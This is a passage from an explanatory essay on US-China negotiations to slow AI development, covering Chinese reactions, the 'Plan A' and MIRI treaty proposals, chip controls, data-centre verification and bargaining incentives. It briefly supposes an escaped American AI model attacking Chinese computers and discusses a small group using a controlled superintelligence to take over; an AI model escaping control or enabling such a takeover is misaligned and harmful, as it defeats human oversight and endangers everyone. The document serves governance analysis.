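Chinese officials and commentators mostly treated the September debate as a new way to hold China back. According to Stan, the commerce ministry called Amodei's essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Stan points out that the ministry was treating one executive's blog post like White House policy. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that fearmongering and confrontation would only hamper efforts to govern AI, and called for open and inclusive development.

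Global Times collected similar opinions from Chinese experts. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, found it contradictory that Amodei wants China's cooperation while trying to deny it chips. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University added that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, doubted that anyone would slow down, because companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". The newspaper belongs to the Communist Party and chooses its experts accordingly, so their agreement is weak evidence about the range of opinion in China.

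Their main charge has a factual basis, however, because Amodei has written that he wants to widen the American lead. From Beijing's perspective, his plan offers second place and fewer chips. Japan accepted second place in 1922, but it got a promise about Pacific bases in return. Amodei would presumably answer that China gains from a lower risk of disaster whoever leads, but Chinese leaders would have to believe that the risk is real and that the United States would not exploit its position.

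Less official voices are more worried about AI itself. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) translates a widely shared post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expects AI to match his own work within a year or so and mourns the loss. He keeps going because other companies would build the same systems and end his career anyway, which is a personal version of the argument from competition. But he also thinks advanced AI should be cheap and open to everyone, and he especially does not want Anthropic to control the most advanced systems. A slowdown that kept Anthropic ahead would address his concern about losing his work but worsen his concern about who controls AI.

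In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) think China's refusal probably reflects the state of its relations with the United States and need not last. Its position may change as Chinese companies find evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, told Global Times that no country could handle AI's challenges alone and that the major economies needed to coordinate. China might therefore discuss common limits even if it rejects a slowdown that comes with export controls.

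### Two plans for an agreement

Neither copying nor better security is likely to extend a seven-month lead enough to allow the many years of slowdown that Lifland thinks necessary. He thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seems determined to race regardless, he thinks the United States should resume as slowly as it can without losing, while trying to slow China down.

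*AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, AI Futures Project, 2026) describes one possible deal, called Plan A, through a story about the future. It stresses that the story is a recommendation, not a forecast. In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. All AI research becomes public so that governments can see what is happening, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier. The two countries also accept what *AI 2040* calls mutually assured compute destruction, a situation like the nuclear balance in which each could destroy the other's AI chips.

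Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that has warned about AI for two decades, published a stricter draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt the advance of dangerous AI capabilities until development could proceed safely. People could keep using today's useful applications.

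| | Plan A | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| AI progress | Continues slowly, with superintelligence in 2040 | Dangerous advances stop until they are safe |
| Research | All of it public | Dangerous research restricted |
| Position of followers | Dozens of companies catch up | Everyone stays below the same limit |
| Main means of control | Open research and monitored chips | Limits on training and tracking of chips |

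The draft treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations, roughly a twentieth of what outsiders think GPT-4 needed in 2022. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be kept at a registered, monitored site. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach the limit, so smaller groups are not an immediate danger. But a fixed limit weakens as methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given result halved every eight months, the limit would have to fall to a 64th of its original level within four years to have the same effect. The draft would slow these improvements by restricting research. Plan A would speed them up by publishing everything, so it depends more on knowing where the chips are.

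### Who would have to join

An AI treaty needs fewer initial members than the Montreal Protocol on ozone did because few countries make the necessary chips. Nvidia designs most of the leading ones in the United States, and TSMC manufactures them, mainly in Taiwan. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and most of the specialized memory comes from South Korea. The governments of the United States, China, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan could together account for nearly every advanced chip as it left the factory. They could also refuse chips to any country that stayed out, much like the Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with non-members.

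Countries that host data centres would also have to join. The Carnegie Endowment mentions Gulf states that offer energy and capital to attract developers, and a company could move its training there if the agreement did not cover them. Most other countries could join later, as they have neither the chips nor the companies to undermine an agreement soon.

This leverage will not last indefinitely, because China is building its own chip industry and export controls give it a stronger reason to do so. Banning sales today widens the American lead but makes chips harder to track later, when more of them come from Chinese factories. The United States could instead offer to relax controls in exchange for inspections, much as richer members of the ozone treaty paid China and India to join. Amodei rejects this trade and wants to cooperate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls".

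Smugglers evade even the present controls on chips. PBS News reported that in early December Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the US Senate he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips. To get an accurate count, governments would have to find the chips they had already lost track of as well as record new ones.

### Checking a data centre without learning its secrets

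Knowing where the chips are does not reveal what they are being used for. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that countries could verify limits on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme requires special-purpose monitoring hardware in each data centre and a separate data centre that both sides have checked and trust.

In one possible version of such a system, the operator declares each job it runs, such as serving customers or training a model of a certain size. The monitoring hardware records samples of the data that pass between the chips, in a scrambled form that inspectors can't read. Inspectors later pick samples at random, and the trusted data centre reruns those pieces of the job. It reports only whether the results match the declaration, so the model stays secret. If 1% of the declared work were false, 300 random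 checks would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one false piece.

Random checks can't find chips that nobody has declared. Friedman notes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A needs declarations covering about 99% of the world's AI computing power. If one government held all of the remaining 1%, it would have enough for a large secret project. At the rate of improvement used earlier, that project would need about four and a half years to do what all the world's chips can do now. Inspectors would have some time to find it, but not the ten years in the story unless they kept reducing the hidden share.

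Much of this verification technology does not exist yet. Leicht and Singer call the science nascent, and Friedman reports that, by Plan A's own assessment, many essential systems still have to be built. In the meantime, human inspectors could do some of the work by entering data centres, counting the chips and checking the cables that would link them into one large training cluster. But both governments would have to let foreigners into some of their most sensitive buildings, which the United States refused to do for biological weapons in 2001. AI in weapons and mobile devices would be even harder to inspect, so an agreement would probably have to leave much of it out.

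Friedman has a deeper objection to calling such a system "trustless", or able to work without trust between the parties. Monitoring can help show whether a country broke a rule, but it can't give the country a reason to keep obeying after its leaders or its relative power change. The parties would also have to trust the original declarations, the hardware, the inspectors and whoever settled disputes. He is right that inspection alone does not sustain an agreement, but it can still help in a stag hunt, where each side prefers to cooperate if the other does, by making each more confident that the other will.

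### What the leader could offer

A follower will stop racing only if the agreement gives it something better than its chance of winning. In *The IAEA Solution* (2022), the political scientists Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager study pacts in which the leader shares its knowledge with a follower that agrees not to race. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear power and inspects them to check that they are not building bombs.

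A hypothetical example shows why both sides might accept a pact. Suppose a race carries a 40% risk of a catastrophe that leaves both with 0. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and the loser 0.2, and the leader has an 80% chance of winning. Racing is then worth about 0.50 to the leader and 0.22 to the laggard. If a pact lowers the risk to 10% and the two divide the same total of 1.2, the leader gains if its share is above 0.56 and the laggard if its share is above 0.24, so many divisions would benefit both.

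The laggard would want a larger share as it catches up, and at least 0.40 once it had an even chance of winning. The leader therefore has reason to make an offer early, while the laggard has reason to wait. Sharing knowledge creates a similar difficulty, because a laggard that has learned everything might resume the race as an equal. The leader could avoid this by promising the larger share from the start. It could also share things that are less useful for racing, such as safety research, cheap access to finished models, or medicines that AI has helped discover.

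Plan A lets the followers catch up completely. That would answer the Chinese complaint about being in second place, but Americans who believe a Chinese lead would be a grave danger would find it hard to accept, because they would have to give up a real lead in exchange for inspections that don't yet work.

### The danger of concentrated power

The AI Futures Project gives another reason for sharing the frontier. If one company reached superintelligence first and managed to control it, a tiny group of people would command the world's only such systems, at least for some months, and could use them to take over. Liu fears a similar future, in which a few companies keep the best AI for themselves, though he and the American group agree about little else.

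Slowing down by using up a lead does nothing about the danger of concentrated power, and widening the lead first may make it worse. But an agreement could also concentrate power. An agency that knew where every chip was and could forbid any training run would give great power to whoever captured it. Two governments that together controlled all advanced AI might use it against their own citizens, or against countries that had no say in the deal. Public research and many competing companies reduce the risk, because outsiders can see what the leaders are doing and have comparable systems of their own. But they also make the agreement harder to enforce, because more people would know how to build dangerous AI if they got enough chips.

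### What the two governments have agreed

In September 2026, around Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States, the American government announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. Amodei welcomed the channel in his second essay. It can prevent dangerous misunderstandings, such as Beijing mistaking an escaped American model's attack on Chinese computers for an act of war, but it does not slow AI development.

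Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to the columnist Catherine Thorbecke, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account was that AI should always remain under human control. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement after the talks included that agreement. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi had at least published their agreement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

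| | Announced | Left unwritten or undecided |
|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | A dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents | Any limit on development |
| November 2026 | A shared wish for guardrails and human control | What the guardrails are, and the promise about military decisions |

Neither summit produced a common pace, a count of chips or a plan for inspections. But small steps have sometimes led to larger ones. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963 and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests less than two months later, although they had been negotiating a test ban for years.

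IFP, a Washington research institute, recommends using the new dialogue to write joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification methods. The two governments could begin this work without agreeing on who is ahead or promising to slow down. The incident channel may also matter if China's position does depend on evidence of danger in its own models, because each side could learn that the other was having the same accidents.
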